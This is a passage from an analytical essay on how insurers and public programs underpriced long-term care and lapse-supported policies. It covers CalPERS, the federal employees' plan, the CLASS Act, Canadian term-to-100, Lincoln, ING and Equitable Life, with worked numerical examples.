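Many early CalPERS policies had inflation protection, which raises the benefit automatically as care gets more expensive. CalMatters (2023) reported that members believed it would also shield them from steep premium increases. Bentley & More, a law firm that later represented members, says CalPERS promised for years that premiums would stay "steady and stable".

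In October 2012 the CalPERS board voted unanimously to raise premiums by 85% for about 114,000 people, after considering 75% earlier that month, according to California Healthline's *CalPERS OKs Long-Term Care Rate Hike, Creation of Alternative Program*. Policyholders were paying $1,400 to $2,400 a year, and the increase would bring that to roughly $2,600 to $4,400. Vellinga (2012), in *CalPERS board adopts long-term care hike*, reported that officials blamed poor investment gains and high claims and said they had no choice. The increase, the program's seventh, took effect in 2015 and 2016. Members with lifetime coverage could avoid it by accepting ten years of benefits instead.

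Policyholders sued in 2013, arguing that their contracts did not allow the increase. A 2021 settlement worth up to $2.7 billion for more than 79,000 people (InvestmentNews, *Long-term care settlement to cost CalPERS as much as $2.7B*, 2021) collapsed because too many opted out. In March 2023 a judge preliminarily approved a smaller deal. It offered $740 million to about 80,000 policyholders, whose average age was then 76, and about $80 million for their lawyers (ThinkAdvisor, *CalPERS Agrees to $820M Long-Term Care Insurance Rate Suit Settlement*, 2023).

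Because nobody outside the plan could absorb a loss, the money for the 2021 deal was to come from the program's own long-term care fund, which also pays claims. Compensating the people who had bought inflation protection would therefore have left less for everyone's care.

In *CalPERS Long-Term Care* (2021), two CalPERS officials, Moulds and Malm, listed five errors in the program's forecasts: investment income was lower than forecast, care needs were worse, policyholders lived longer, fewer policies lapsed, and there were more claims. All five made the policies more expensive to provide, and private insurers made the same errors. The list doesn't rank them, so it doesn't show how much of the shortfall came from fewer lapses.

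After seven premium increases, the program was still just 69% funded, and CalPERS stopped taking new customers and approved a further increase of 77%. *CalPERS Long-Term Care Program Bleeds Policyholders Dry via 10X Higher Premiums* (Grossman, 2021), a blog post by a financial analyst who held a CalPERS policy, described the extreme underfunding. The editor of Naked Capitalism, the blog that published it, wrote in an introduction that CalPERS's increases were far out of line with those of any other significant program. The editor thought underpricing alone could hardly explain them and suspected mismanagement as well. The comparison with other insurers is fair. Delay could explain part of the difference, since a late correction has to be much larger than an early one, but CalPERS began raising premiums fairly early. Its 2012 decision to invest more conservatively probably made the increases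 larger, because safer investments usually earn less.

Thirty years after its first sale, CalPERS is still revising its forecast of claims. Its yearly valuations report the program's margin, which is its surplus or deficit as a percentage. In the 2024 valuation, new assumptions about lapses and deaths improved the margin by about one point, while new assumptions about morbidity worsened it by 3.3 points. In 2025, the lapse update barely changed the margin, and the morbidity update lowered it by another 2.8 points. Private insurers also corrected their lapse assumptions first and their claims assumptions later.

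Another rate increase cut the 2024 deficit from almost 32% to less than 11%. At the end of June 2025, CalPERS reported that the program was 97% funded, with a deficit of 6.6%.

CalPERS is good evidence that an insurer can misprice long-term care coverage without seeking a profit. It also weakens the excuse that state regulators caused the trouble by refusing rate increases, because the CalPERS board could raise premiums by its own vote. But CalPERS started with no more data than private insurers had in 1995, and it relied on the same actuarial profession for advice. When United Health Actuarial Services, an outside firm, valued the program in 2012, it ran one projection using the industry's standard claims assumptions and another giving full weight to the program's own experience. A public plan that uses the industry's assumptions can inherit errors made by profit-seeking companies, so the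 CalPERS case doesn't rule out profit as an earlier cause.

### The federal employees' program

The Federal Long Term Care Insurance Program opened in 2002 for government workers and their families. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, oversees it, but the private insurer John Hancock provides the coverage. By 2009 only about 5% of those eligible had joined.

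By 2002 the industry knew that customers were keeping their policies, but the Federal Long Term Care Insurance Program still charged too little. In 2016 premiums rose by as much as 126% for some enrollees. In late 2022, with another large increase coming, the Office of Personnel Management said it would stop accepting applications for two years. It would still consider applications submitted by December 19, but officials wanted those applicants to have their "eyes wide open", according to Government Executive's *OPM Will Suspend Long Term Care Insurance Applications* (2022).

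The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) suspended applications for federal long-term care insurance so it could work out with John Hancock what benefits to offer and at what price. The law requires premiums to reasonably reflect the cost of the benefits, and two years later the agency still could not set them. It extended the suspension, citing volatile care costs and a "diminished insurance market" (OPM, 2024). In November 2026 it extended the suspension for two more years, for a total of six, according to Federal News Network's *Federal long-term care insurance program to remain suspended for another two years* (2026). Existing customers keep their coverage but can't increase it.

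Closing the program to new applicants at least stops OPM from selling more policies at a price it doesn't trust. Most private insurers also stopped selling, though usually after they had missed their profit targets.

This program is a much weaker test of the profit motive than CalPERS because John Hancock is a commercial insurer. The policies it sold to the public between 2012 and 2014 have also needed large premium increases. A 2006 GAO report referred in its title to the program's "unique profit structure". The errors show that government sponsorship did not protect customers, but they can't show how a plan would have done without a private insurer. OPM's complaint about a diminished market also suggests how much the program depends on the remaining companies.

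### A federal plan open to everyone

In March 2010 Congress went further and created a plan that the government would run itself. The Community Living Assistance Services and Supports (CLASS) Act was part of the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health care law. Working adults could join voluntarily, whatever their health. To qualify for benefits, they had to pay premiums for five years and earn at least about $1,120 a year in at least three of them. After that, anyone who could no longer manage basic daily activities would receive an average of at least $50 a day in cash for as long as they needed it. Premiums had to cover the whole cost, with no taxpayer subsidy.

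The main unknown in the CLASS plan was who would join, whereas private insurers had misjudged how long customers would keep their policies. People who expect to need care have more reason to buy insurance, a problem actuaries call adverse selection. Private insurers limit it by asking about applicants' health, but the CLASS Act did not allow that.

Suppose 100 people join a program and ten of them will each collect $90,000. Split equally, each member's share is $9,000 over time. If half of the 90 healthy members decide that is too much and leave, the remaining 55 people owe about $16,400 each, which gives more healthy members a reason to leave. Actuaries call this cycle a death spiral. The ten who will claim stay, because even the higher price is far less than the $90,000 they will collect.

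Lapses therefore threatened CLASS, though private insurers had counted on them for income. A working group at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) worried that members could legally "game" the program by skipping payments and coming back later, according to HHS's *Report on the Actuarial, Marketing, and Legal Analyses of the CLASS Program*.

### What the actuaries calculated

In May 2009, Richard Foster, then chief actuary at the agency that runs Medicare, wrote that making the CLASS program actuarially sound might be impossible. In July he wrote that, after 36 years as an actuary, he believed it would "collapse in short order" and need large federal subsidies. Thune (2011), a Republican senator who wanted to repeal the law, quoted both messages in his Senate speech *CLASS Act*.

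The bill then called for an average premium of no more than $65 a month. In the American Academy of Actuaries' *Actuarial Issues and Policy Implications of a Federal Long-Term Care Insurance Program* (2009), a joint group from the two main actuarial bodies estimated that the fund would run out of money by 2021 with an average benefit of $75 a day, or by 2027 with $50 a day. The group warned that its estimates were optimistic because they assumed only modest adverse selection. Later estimates were mostly higher.

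| Estimate | Average monthly premium needed |
|---|---|
| Actuarial bodies, July 2009, $50 a day | $110 |
| Actuarial bodies, July 2009, $75 a day | $160 |
| Foster, November 2009, House bill | $180 |
| Foster, April 2010, after the law passed | about $240 |
| HHS, 2011, if 2% of those eligible join | $235 to $391 |
| HHS, 2011, with severe adverse selection | up to $3,000 |

The last figure, $3,000 a month, is twice the benefit of $50 a day, or about $1,500 a month. Ignoring interest and inflation, five years of those premiums would pay for ten years of benefits. A plan would need to charge that much only if nearly everyone who joined later claimed benefits for many years.

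Foster also predicted that from 2025 the program would pay out more than it collected in premiums. This is weak evidence against the plan, although opponents emphasized it. Any insurance with level premiums eventually pays out more than it collects, and a sound fund covers the gap from its savings. Foster acknowledged that a properly funded program would show the same pattern in the federal budget. His serious objection was that healthy people would not join.

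### Why Congress passed it anyway

The early premiums made CLASS attractive to lawmakers, because Congress judges a bill by its cost over ten years, and for the first five years enrollees would pay in and nobody could claim. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the program would reduce the ten-year cost of the health law by $70 billion. In a 2011 hearing recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Class Canceled* (2012), Representative Joseph Pitts, a Republican, called this a "budgetary gimmick". Senator Kent Conrad, a leading Democrat on budget matters, had already compared the program to a Ponzi scheme.

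Supporters replied that they had proposed the program, including its five-year wait, years before the health law and its budget rules, according to The New Republic. This is a good answer to the charge that they designed the wait to produce savings, but the savings may still have made Congress less willing to listen to actuaries. Even without shareholders, the government had a reason to like a product that brought in money early and paid claims late.

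Supporters also had a strong case that people needed the program. Nearly seven in ten people turning 65 would eventually need help with daily life, only 2.8% of Americans had long-term care insurance, and private insurers turned away many people who were already ill.

In July 2009 a Senate committee adopted an amendment by Senator Judd Gregg requiring the program to be solvent for 75 years. The actuaries welcomed the requirement but warned that it might be impossible to meet. Because the fund was forecast to run out of money at a premium of $65 a month, the government would have to charge more, and the requirement did not settle whether healthy people would buy at the higher price. After the law passed, HHS had to address that question.

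### What stopped it

HHS spent 19 months trying to design a workable plan. It paid for two separate actuarial models and asked outside experts to review them in June 2011. The experts found the methods credible but said nobody could determine in advance how severe adverse selection would be, because no similar program had ever existed.

The department then asked whether the behavioral assumption behind the price was believable, which state regulators had rarely done with insurers' lapse forecasts. A premium of $235 to $391 was sound by definition if 2% of eligible people joined. But private policies with similar benefits cost healthy buyers much less, and most buyers preferred a larger daily benefit for a few years to $50 a day for life, so HHS concluded that 2% participation was not plausible at that price.

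Bob Yee, the program's chief actuary, had worked on designs that might avoid the problem. One would start with large employers and admit individuals only after enough workers had joined. It would also raise the minimum earnings to $12,000 a year and cut benefits sharply after five years of claims. Early modeling put the premium at about $99 to $106 a month. Another idea was to pay nothing for 15 years if the need for care came from a serious condition the member already had when joining.

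These solutions might not have been legal. Greenlee (2011), the program's administrator, explained to the health secretary in *Memorandum on the CLASS Program* that each change that made the plan more solvent also made a court more likely to find it illegal. If the government lost such a case after people had enrolled, the program would probably have to end, and the law did not say what would happen to its members. Health secretary Kathleen Sebelius suspended CLASS on October 14, 2011.

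Representative Frank Pallone, a Democrat, told the 2011 hearing that the department had given up too soon. He noted that it had dismissed Yee the month before and had never convened the advisory council the law required. His complaint was partly justified, because Yee's designs might have worked if Congress had changed the law to allow them. Steve Schoonveld, who co-chaired the actuaries' task force, said the department's report appeared to validate their concerns. But that report was also a forecast, and there were never any claims data to test it against.

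The actuaries had been making nearly the same arguments since 2009. The arguments had an effect because, under the 75-year rule, the health secretary could not launch the program without finding that it would stay solvent, and the law barred her from using taxpayers' money to cover a shortfall. Private insurers had only needed to file assumptions that regulators would accept, and they could hope to raise premiums later. The CLASS Act also allowed increases, but it exempted retired members over 65 who had paid for 20 years, so the increases would have fallen on everyone else.

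CLASS was also much easier to stop because no one had enrolled yet. CalPERS had to choose between raising premiums on retirees and running out of money for their care, while HHS could cancel CLASS without taking coverage away from anyone. The Obama administration at first threatened to veto a repeal, but Congress repealed the act in January 2013.

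## Life insurance and annuities that customers kept

Canadian actuaries had guidance on lapse-supported policies before most American companies sold any long-term care insurance. The Canadian Institute of Actuaries issued it in 1985 after a scare over term-to-100 life insurance. It advised insurers to rarely assume an ultimate lapse rate above 3% when setting reserves. Ten years later, the American task force on long-term care reserves proposed a limit of 8%.

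### Term-to-100 in Canada

Despite its name, term-to-100 is permanent life insurance. Customers pay a level premium until they die or turn 100, and those who stop early usually get nothing back. The insurer guarantees the premium, so it can't charge more if fewer customers leave than it expected.

In late 1982 policyholders and agents began asking Canada's federal insurance department about these policies, and members of Parliament soon did too. Roger MacDonald of the department described what followed at the Society of Actuaries panel where Philip Gold presented his pricing example. Insurers assumed ultimate lapse rates from 0% to 7.2% in their 1983 reserve calculations. Some of the department's actuaries wanted insurers to assume 0%, while others would accept a higher rate with a ceiling. The department tested an example policy for a 30-year-old nonsmoker, who paid $3.65 a year for each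 $1,000 of cover.

| Assumed ultimate lapse rate | Yearly premium needed per $1,000 of cover |
|---|---|
| 5% | $3.00 |
| 3%, falling to 1% in old age | $4.25 |
| 0% | $6.74 |

The $3.65 premium comfortably covered the cost at 5% but only about half of it at 0%. According to MacDonald, at least two companies did not have enough capital to set up reserves at 0%.

At the end of 1984, the department told insurers to set reserves without counting on gains from lapses, and the Institute's guidance followed. The 3% was a ceiling, and actuaries were to use a lower rate if the buyers were sophisticated, the policies were large or a lapse would cost the customer a lot. After the department reviewed 150 insurers' reports for 1986, MacDonald knew of none that had broken the guidance.

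The guidance covered reserves, but insurers could still set prices as they liked. Gold told the panel that some actuaries priced at an ultimate lapse rate of 6%, though 3% to 5% was probably common. He thought 2% was reasonable. Ordinary life policies often lapsed at 5% to 10% a year, but their holders could take a cash value and switch to something cheaper. A term-to-100 customer had no cash value, and after 20 years a new policy would probably cost more than the old one.

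Gold was right about the customers. *Lapse Experience Under Lapse-Supported Products* (LeBel, 2005) reports that studies the Institute published in 1999 and 2003 found ultimate lapse rates of 1% to 2%. *Lapse Experience under Lapse-Supported Policies* (LeBel, 2008) reports that updated studies found rates of 0.5% to 2%, though the data were thin beyond the twentieth policy year.

*The math of life insurance pt. 1*, an article in the trade magazine Investment Executive, gives a harsher account. It puts the assumed lapse rate at 5% to 6% and the actual rate at 1% to 2%, falling below 0.3% for the oldest policies. It also describes a pool of customers that insurers expected to be largely empty by year 40 but that was nearly full. This last claim is exaggerated. A policy sold in 1983 did not reach its fortieth year until 2023, and even at a lapse rate of 1%, a third of customers would have left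 by then, not counting deaths.

Insurers repriced from 2010 onward, 25 years after the guidance, according to Investment Executive. Low interest rates probably contributed to the repricing, since Gold had calculated that a return of 7.2% instead of 8% would cut the profit on his policy from $3.84 to $0.51 per $1,000. Since 2018 Canadian regulators have also required insurers to hold extra capital against the risk that too few customers lapse.

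### American term insurance

American insurers could not sell the Canadian product successfully because state laws required permanent policies to have cash values. Those laws were a response to "tontine" policies, which insurers sold in the late 1800s and which depended on people leaving. Tontines paid no dividends for 10 to 20 years and then divided the accumulated money among customers who had kept paying. The companies spent much of that money on commissions and their own growth, and a New York investigation exposed the abuses in 1905. Philip Polkinghorn told the 1987 panel that the industry had once won an amendment to New York's rules that let insurers sell policies without guaranteed cash values if they notified customers in red ink, and that one company printed its entire policy in red.

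Insurers could still rely on lapses in term insurance, which covers a fixed number of years. At a Society of Actuaries meeting in October 1998, an actuary presented a profit projection for a group of 30-year policies with level premiums. He assumed that 12% to 15% of customers would lapse in the first year and that the rate would gradually fall to between 5% and 8%, which gave a profit of $103,000 in today's money. If nobody lapsed, the policies would lose $942,000, according to the figures Glenn Daily reproduced in *Lapse-supported pricing*.

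The second figure is a stress test, since some people will always outgrow their need for term insurance or find a cheaper policy. But the possible loss is nine times the expected gain. If profit fell in a straight line between the two cases, lapses 10% below plan would eliminate it. The actual relationship is less simple, because lapses in the first few years cost an insurer money.

### Guaranteed universal life and Lincoln

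A universal life insurance policy has an account that the customer pays into. The insurer adds interest and deducts monthly charges, and the cover normally ends if the account runs out and the customer pays no more. Many insurers added a guarantee that the cover would continue, even with an empty account, as long as the customer paid a set minimum premium. The guarantee made the policy very similar to term-to-100, because the cash value eventually ran out but the cover continued.

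In spring 2004 Joseph Belth, who published the newsletter *The Insurance Forum*, warned of "a Potential Financial Disaster for the Life Insurance Business" in the title of an article about these guarantees. In August 2005 the rating agency Moody's called the price competition over these policies "one of the more serious long-term credit issues" facing life insurers, partly because of the lapse assumptions. That December LeBel told American actuaries that the Canadian results were a reasonable starting point, with adjustments for differences such as cash values and commissions. He expected actuaries to keep debating which ultimate lapse rate to use in prices and reserves until they had studies of American policies.

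That took another 17 years. For the third quarter of 2022, Lincoln Financial (2022) reported a net loss of $2.6 billion, of which $2.0 billion came from its yearly review of assumptions. ThinkAdvisor's *Lincoln Financial Posts $2.6B Loss on Reserve and Goodwill Changes* (2022) attributed a $2.2 billion increase in reserves to data showing that people aged 75 and over were keeping these policies more often than expected. But the lapse assumption accounted for somewhat less than $2.2 billion, according to the breakdown that Randal Freitag, the chief financial officer, gave in Lincoln Financial's *Q3 2022 Earnings Call* (2022).

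| Part of the assumption review | Effect on operating earnings |
|---|---|
| Customer behavior in guaranteed universal life | –$1.8 billion |
| Death rates | –$223 million |
| Morbidity | –$106 million |
| Higher charges from two reinsurers | –$81 million |
| Annuities and other businesses | +$224 million |

About 70% of the $1.8 billion came from a lower long-term lapse rate. The rest came from a drop in lapses at the start of the pandemic, which Lincoln no longer expected to reverse.

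An analyst asked Freitag what ultimate lapse rate Lincoln was now using. He replied that about 1.2% of policies had been ending each year, with 0.5% cashed in and 0.7% lapsing. He said that under the new model, about 8% more policies would stay in force over the next decade than under the old one, or roughly 10,000 of 128,000. The charge comes to about $175,000 for each extra policy, although it also covers years after that decade.

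Freitag explained that Lincoln had little data of its own. Customers don't have to decide whether to keep paying until their accounts run out, which can take many years. In 2022 an industry study of nine companies gave Lincoln enough data to change its forecast. The Society of Actuaries presumed this was the study Prudential had cited a quarter earlier, when it added $1 billion to its reserves for similar policies.

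This is a fair reason for Lincoln's uncertainty, but it doesn't explain why its best guess was so high. The Canadian data had been available since 1999, and LeBel had recommended it to American actuaries twice. Lincoln could reasonably have doubted that its customers would behave like Canadians, but without data, it had no better reason to assume they would leave more often.

The accounts Lincoln files with regulators changed less. They already contained larger reserves for these policies, and Lincoln expected to add only $550 million. It also expected to recover about half of that within a year if interest rates stayed where they were.

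### Variable annuities and ING

In a variable annuity, the customer gives an insurer money to invest in mutual funds and provide an income in retirement. Many insurers also guaranteed a minimum amount, however the funds performed. This guarantee is worth little when markets rise and a great deal when they fall. British insurers had made a related promise by guaranteeing annuity rates.

ING, a Dutch bank and insurer, sold most of its guaranteed annuities in the United States between 2003 and 2009. Share prices rose for much of that time, so its early data on how many customers left came from people with little reason to value the guarantee. After the 2008 crash, fewer customers left than ING had forecast. As ING's *Four questions to help understand the charge on US Insurance Closed Block* (2011) explained, the guarantee often gave them a better investment than they could find elsewhere.

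ING had already written off €975 million of sales costs on these annuities at the end of 2010. It reported then that, from January 2011, its reserves would have "a significant buffer" above the 50% confidence level, at which reserves are as likely as not to be enough. In December 2011, ING (2011) announced a charge of €0.9 billion to €1.1 billion after reviewing its assumptions, part of which restored the reserves to the 50% level. Difficult markets had probably used up some of the buffer. The review also changed forecasts of deaths and of how customers would use their benefits, but ING described the lapse revision as the most significant.

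The final charge was €1.1 billion. The charge and losses on investments that ING held to protect its capital produced a pre-tax loss of €1.35 billion in the insurance business that quarter, according to ING (2012). Mike Smith, who ran the American annuity business, told analysts that the new assumptions drew on experience from before and after the crisis. He also said it was very difficult to predict whether the assumptions would prove accurate, because so many factors influenced customers.

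An insurer can get the average lapse rate right and still lose money on such a guarantee. Suppose it has 1,000 customers, and markets are equally likely to do well or badly over the next ten years. In good markets 10% of customers leave each year, and the guarantee costs nothing. In bad markets only 2% leave each year, and each customer who remains after ten years costs the insurer $30,000. If the insurer assumes the average lapse rate of 6% in both cases, it expects 539 customers to remain and bad markets to cost it $16.2 million. In bad markets 817 customers actually remain, and the cost is $24.5 million.

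### Customers stay when it pays to stay

With all these products, customers are more likely to keep a contract as it becomes more valuable to them, and therefore more expensive for the insurer. Actuaries had understood this for decades. The Canadian Institute assumed a lapse rate below 3% partly because it expected customers to lapse less often if they had more to lose.

In the earlier example, the customer pays $287 a year for 25 years and then receives $40,000 of care. At 6% annual interest, the remaining premiums and the future benefit have these values at different points.

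| Customer is about to pay | Value of the benefit | Value of the remaining premiums | Gain from staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| First premium | $9,300 | $3,900 | $5,400 |
| Eleventh premium | $16,700 | $3,000 | $13,700 |
| Twenty-first premium | $29,900 | $1,300 | $28,600 |

If the customer quits instead, the insurer saves the amount in the last column. A lapse after 20 years therefore saves the insurer five times as much as a lapse at the start, but a customer who understands the policy is least likely to quit then.

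The gain is even larger for someone who expects to claim soon. Haçarız and colleagues conclude that if the people most likely to die are the least likely to drop their life insurance, lapse-supported premiums magnify the insurer's losses from attracting high-risk customers. Investors make this worse when they buy unwanted policies that would have lapsed and keep paying the premiums. But Gold pointed out that if few customers leave, the healthy ones stay too, which keeps the group's death rate low. He thought this would recover some, but not all, of the money that insurers lost from low lapses.

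Insurers can also pay customers to give up their policies. Gold described a cash payment that term-to-100 customers could take only at age 70. He set it about halfway between the premiums they had paid and the reserve the insurer held for them, so the insurer gained from everyone who accepted. If half of customers accepted, profit rose from $3.84 to $4.21 per $1,000. But the insurer then depended on a guess, made 30 years ahead, about how many customers would accept.

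### Why insurers compete this way

The economists Daniel Gottlieb and Kent Smetters, in *Lapse-Based Insurance* (2021), trace this kind of pricing to life insurance buyers who underestimate the chance that they will forget to pay or will need the money for something else. Buyers who are sure they will keep a policy choose the lowest premium, even if the insurer charges less by keeping the money of customers who leave instead of paying them their share of the fund. Competition then pushes other insurers to do the same. Insurers need not make unusual profits, since they pass the gains from people who leave to those who stay.

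Daily saw this kind of competition when a 73-year-old client asked him about a $1 million policy. An agent had offered it for $27,460 a year, while a company that sold directly, with much lower selling costs, quoted $34,490. The agent's company charged $15.39 per $1,000 for insurance at age 92, but $100.35 on the policies it sold to corporations and wealthy customers. Daily suspected that the company expected few of its ordinary customers to keep their policies that long. In a standard disclosure form, the company had said that its projections would not suffer if more of them did.

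Gottlieb and Smetters's explanation depends on customers leaving more often than they expect to. This is plausible for ordinary life insurance, where a 1988 Society of Actuaries study found an average lapse rate of 6% from the eleventh policy year on. But with the Canadian policies and Lincoln's, the buyers who expected to stay were more accurate than the insurers. LeBel concluded from the Canadian studies that these customers understood what they would lose by leaving. Couples who had insured their lives together lapsed even less often, and he thought this might be because they were better informed.

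## Equitable Life and its regulators

Equitable Life was a British insurer, founded in 1762 and owned by its customers. It sold pensions with a promise about retirement income. The promise cost the company nothing for decades but eventually cost it £1.5 billion. Equitable stopped taking new customers in December 2000. More than a million customers may have been affected, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The inquiries that followed published an unusually full record of what the company's actuaries and the government's regulators knew, and when.

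### A guaranteed income for life

From the late 1950s until June 1988, Equitable sold pension policies that built up a fund, which the customer exchanged at retirement for an annuity, an income for life. An annuity rate is the yearly income a fund buys, as a percentage of the fund. Customers could take the market rate on the day they retired or a guaranteed annuity rate fixed in the policy, whichever was higher. In 2000 these policies made up 20% of Equitable's liabilities, according to the Geneva Association (2016).

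Suppose an insurer guarantees £10,980 a year on a fund of £100,000. It can just afford this if it earns 7% interest and pays for 15 years. In the table, every customer lives exactly as long as expected.

| Market interest rate | Expected years of payment | Income £100,000 buys at market rates | Cost of paying £10,980 a year | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | £13,150 | £83,500 | none |
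| 7% | 15 | £10,980 | £100,000 | none |
| 5% | 15 | £9,630 | £114,000 | £14,000 |
| 5% | 19 | £8,270 | £132,700 | £32,700 |

When interest rates are 10%, nobody uses the guarantee because the market pays more, but at 5% everyone should use it. Four extra years of life at that rate add more to the cost of the guarantee than the fall in interest rates from 7% to 5% did, and an insurer can't expect gains in lifespan to reverse as interest rates sometimes do.

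The real guarantees assumed interest of at most 7%. This looked safe in October 1975, when Equitable raised its guaranteed rates and government bonds were yielding around 16%. But the rates also covered money that customers would pay in later, and Equitable went on selling the policies until 1988. Penrose, in *Annuity Guarantees*, part of a government inquiry published in 2004, found this especially difficult to understand. Equitable knew how to limit such a promise, since its group pension policies let it revise the rates for future payments every five years. It also charged university teachers extra for a guaranteed rate.

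In 1959 a study group of the Insurance Institute of London also warned insurers that falling death rates could cause losses on retirement annuities. It added that fierce competition was holding down the margins that might absorb those losses.

### The bonus that was meant to cover the cost

Equitable's customers shared in its profits through bonuses. The society added some bonuses regularly and could not take them back. It set a final bonus only when the customer retired and did not guarantee the amount. Its managers assumed that if the guaranteed rates ever became valuable, they could cut the final bonus of anyone who used them.

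Penrose, a Scottish judge, dated this plan to early 1983 at the latest. A fall in interest rates in the autumn of 1982 had briefly made the guarantee worth using. He found no sign that the directors asked a lawyer before 1998 whether the contracts allowed such cuts, and the society did not explain the policy to customers until 1996. In January 1985, a member of staff wrote to one customer that the guarantee would ensure "an attractive level of benefit" if interest rates were low.

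Christopher Headdon, the society's appointed actuary (the person legally responsible for checking an insurer's finances), explained the method to directors in September 1998. His example was a £100,000 fund, including a £20,000 final bonus, with a guaranteed annuity rate of 10%. If the market rate was 9%, the fund bought an annuity of £9,000 a year. If the customer insisted on the guaranteed rate, Equitable cut the final bonus to £10,000, so the remaining £90,000 also bought £9,000 a year. The next table extends his example to other market rates.

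| Market annuity rate | Yearly income with the bonus cut | Yearly income with the full bonus | Shortfall with the bonus cut | Shortfall with the full bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £10,000 | £10,000 | none | none |
| 9% | £9,000 | £10,000 | none | £11,100 |
| 8% | £8,000 | £10,000 | none | £25,000 |
| 7.5% | £8,000 | £10,000 | £6,700 | £33,300 |

As long as the society could cut the bonus, the guarantee cost it nothing until market rates fell below 8%. Headdon told directors he would set up a reserve of about £100 million for the guarantees. He estimated the cost at up to £1.5 billion if the society had to apply the guaranteed rates to the full bonus as well.

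Equitable also argued that it could hold a smaller reserve because not everyone would use the guarantee. About 35,000 policies matured while the bonus cuts applied, and only about 1,500 customers took the guaranteed annuity. This 4% rate was a poor guide to what customers would do if the cuts ended, because the cuts had removed most people's reason to choose the guarantee.

### Warnings from 1993 on

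Market rates fell below the guaranteed ones again in late 1993, recovered briefly, and stayed below from 1995. In November 1993 Andrew Soundy, an actuary at the society, told the chief executive, Roy Ranson, that people might think the bonus cuts underhand. Two months later he wrote that Equitable was "effectively reneging on its guarantees". He thought the worst outcome would be having to change the practice and compensate people who had already retired.

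Soundy proposed that all customers with guaranteed annuity rates (GARs) should share the cost. Headdon objected that after 20 years this would leave pensions 15% lower than under the existing policy. Soundy then suggested that each year the society should lower these customers' bonuses by just enough to pay for that year's retirements. He advised against building a reserve in advance because there was no statistical basis for deciding its size. Soundy was junior to both Headdon and Ranson, who kept the existing policy. Headdon had already told Ranson that openness had to be balanced against "not drawing attention to the existence of the GARs".

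The regulators heard about the guarantee at almost the same time. Insurers were supervised first by the trade department, then by the Treasury and then by the Financial Services Authority (FSA), and the Government Actuary's Department (GAD) advised all three. According to a note of a meeting on 30 November 1993, Ranson told GAD that the society guaranteed a rate of about 7%, and that it would be reasonable to pay the final bonus only to customers who gave up the guarantee. Penrose doubted that the note was fully accurate.

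The issue became public in 1998. Sun Life of Canada had set aside £140 million for guarantees at an insurer it had bought, and a financial adviser, Stuart Bayliss, said that Equitable was not following its own policy documents. By December GAD was insisting on a full reserve for most of the guaranteed policies, because their contracts promised an annuity and not just a sum of money. Equitable's managers calculated that reserving the whole £1.5 billion would wipe out its spare assets and leave nothing for bonuses. Its barristers considered a court challenge but decided that the reasoning behind the demand was "forceful".

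Equitable bought reinsurance instead and counted it toward the reserve. The regulators let it take credit for £809 million in 1998, £1,098 million in 1999 and £808 million in 2000, although the arrangement had "no economic substance at all", according to the Parliamentary Ombudsman's *Equitable Life* (2008). They allowed the first credit before Equitable had concluded the contract. They also did not know about a side letter by Headdon, under which the contract would be canceled if claims exceeded £100 million. The Treasury minister Ruth Kelly read Penrose's description of the letter to Parliament (Hansard, 2004).

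### The House of Lords ruling

Equitable went to court in January 1999 to confirm that it could cut the bonuses. It chose Alan Hyman, a former customer who had complained, as the defendant. Its lawyers called its case "solid". The High Court ruled for the society, though the judge criticized it for not explaining the policy well enough, according to The Independent. In January 2000 the Court of Appeal reversed the decision. Five days later the board declared bonuses at the previous year's level, which gave pension customers total growth of 12%.

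On 20 July 2000 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, also ruled against Equitable. The directors had discretion over bonuses but could not use it to defeat the terms of a contract. The society had to pay the same final bonus to all its customers who shared in profits, according to HM Treasury's *The Prudential Regulation of the Equitable Life Assurance Society* (2009). It therefore could not make only the customers with guarantees bear the cost of them, and customers without guarantees had to share it.

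The society could have protected those customers earlier. When it began selling pensions without the guarantee in 1988, it kept old and new policies in one fund, partly so that it could advertise the old policies' investment record. While the Hyman case was pending, its solicitors suggested a separate fund for new money, but Equitable did not pursue the idea.

After the ruling, Equitable tried to sell itself and found no buyer. It closed to new customers on 8 December 2000 and cut the value of existing policies the following July. Yet the ruling's £1.5 billion cost was less than 5% of the society's £32 billion fund. Penrose calculated that the society had also lost £1.8 billion by the end of 2000 by paying retiring customers more than their share of the assets. Kelly explained in a later debate that during the 1980s it had moved from regular bonuses toward final ones, for which it held no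 reserves. The managers who took over after the crisis disputed that these overpayments caused the 2001 cuts.

### What a regulator could have calculated

The Ombudsman, Ann Abraham, called her report "a decade of regulatory failure" and made ten findings of maladministration. Regulators had let Ranson serve as both chief executive and appointed actuary from 1991 to 1997, though they relied on the appointed actuary to warn them about management. They did not verify the society's finances or question whether it could afford its bonuses. They noticed the policy of cutting final bonuses but did not consider its implications. American state regulators had also not checked insurers' lapse forecasts.

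Abraham and Penrose disagreed about how much the society had disclosed. Abraham found that its early regulatory returns set out the nature and extent of the guarantees in full. Penrose wrote that the society's references to the guarantees described neither properly. The returns were some 400 pages long by the late 1990s, so regulators could easily have missed something. But poor disclosure is a weak excuse for the regulators after the 1993 meeting, because they had the power to demand more information.

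Estimating the cost of the guarantees required the value of the guaranteed policies, the guaranteed rates and the market rates. At 1993 market rates, the estimate would have been small, since Headdon put the difference between guaranteed and market rates at about 2%. By September 1998, the rates guaranteed after 1975 were about 25% above the market. A regulator in 1993 would therefore have had to ask what would happen if interest rates fell further and people lived longer. Nobody could say then how far rates would fall, but the society's actuaries had been worrying about lower rates since 1982.

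Regulators could also judge how large the loss could be without a court ruling. GAD demanded a full reserve more than a year and a half before the House of Lords ruled. According to Abraham, if regulators had refused to count the reinsurance, Equitable could not have declared a bonus in March 1999, and the public would have had a clear warning.

Until the ruling, it was not settled whether the society could cut the bonuses or make customers with guarantees bear the whole cost. Good lawyers disagreed about the first question, and the society's own lawyers thought it could do the second even after it lost in the Court of Appeal. But Penrose rejected the claim that the result was "beyond reasonable contemplation". Some people in the industry had thought the bonus cuts untenable, and by July 1999 Equitable's own contingency plans included losing on both points. Even without being able to predict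 the judgment, a regulator could have asked whether the society would survive losing.

The FSA asked Equitable to show in its returns what losing the case might cost, but it didn't follow up. The government later accepted that this was maladministration, but maintained that the FSA had no power to insist and that following up would therefore not have changed the returns.

### Blame and compensation

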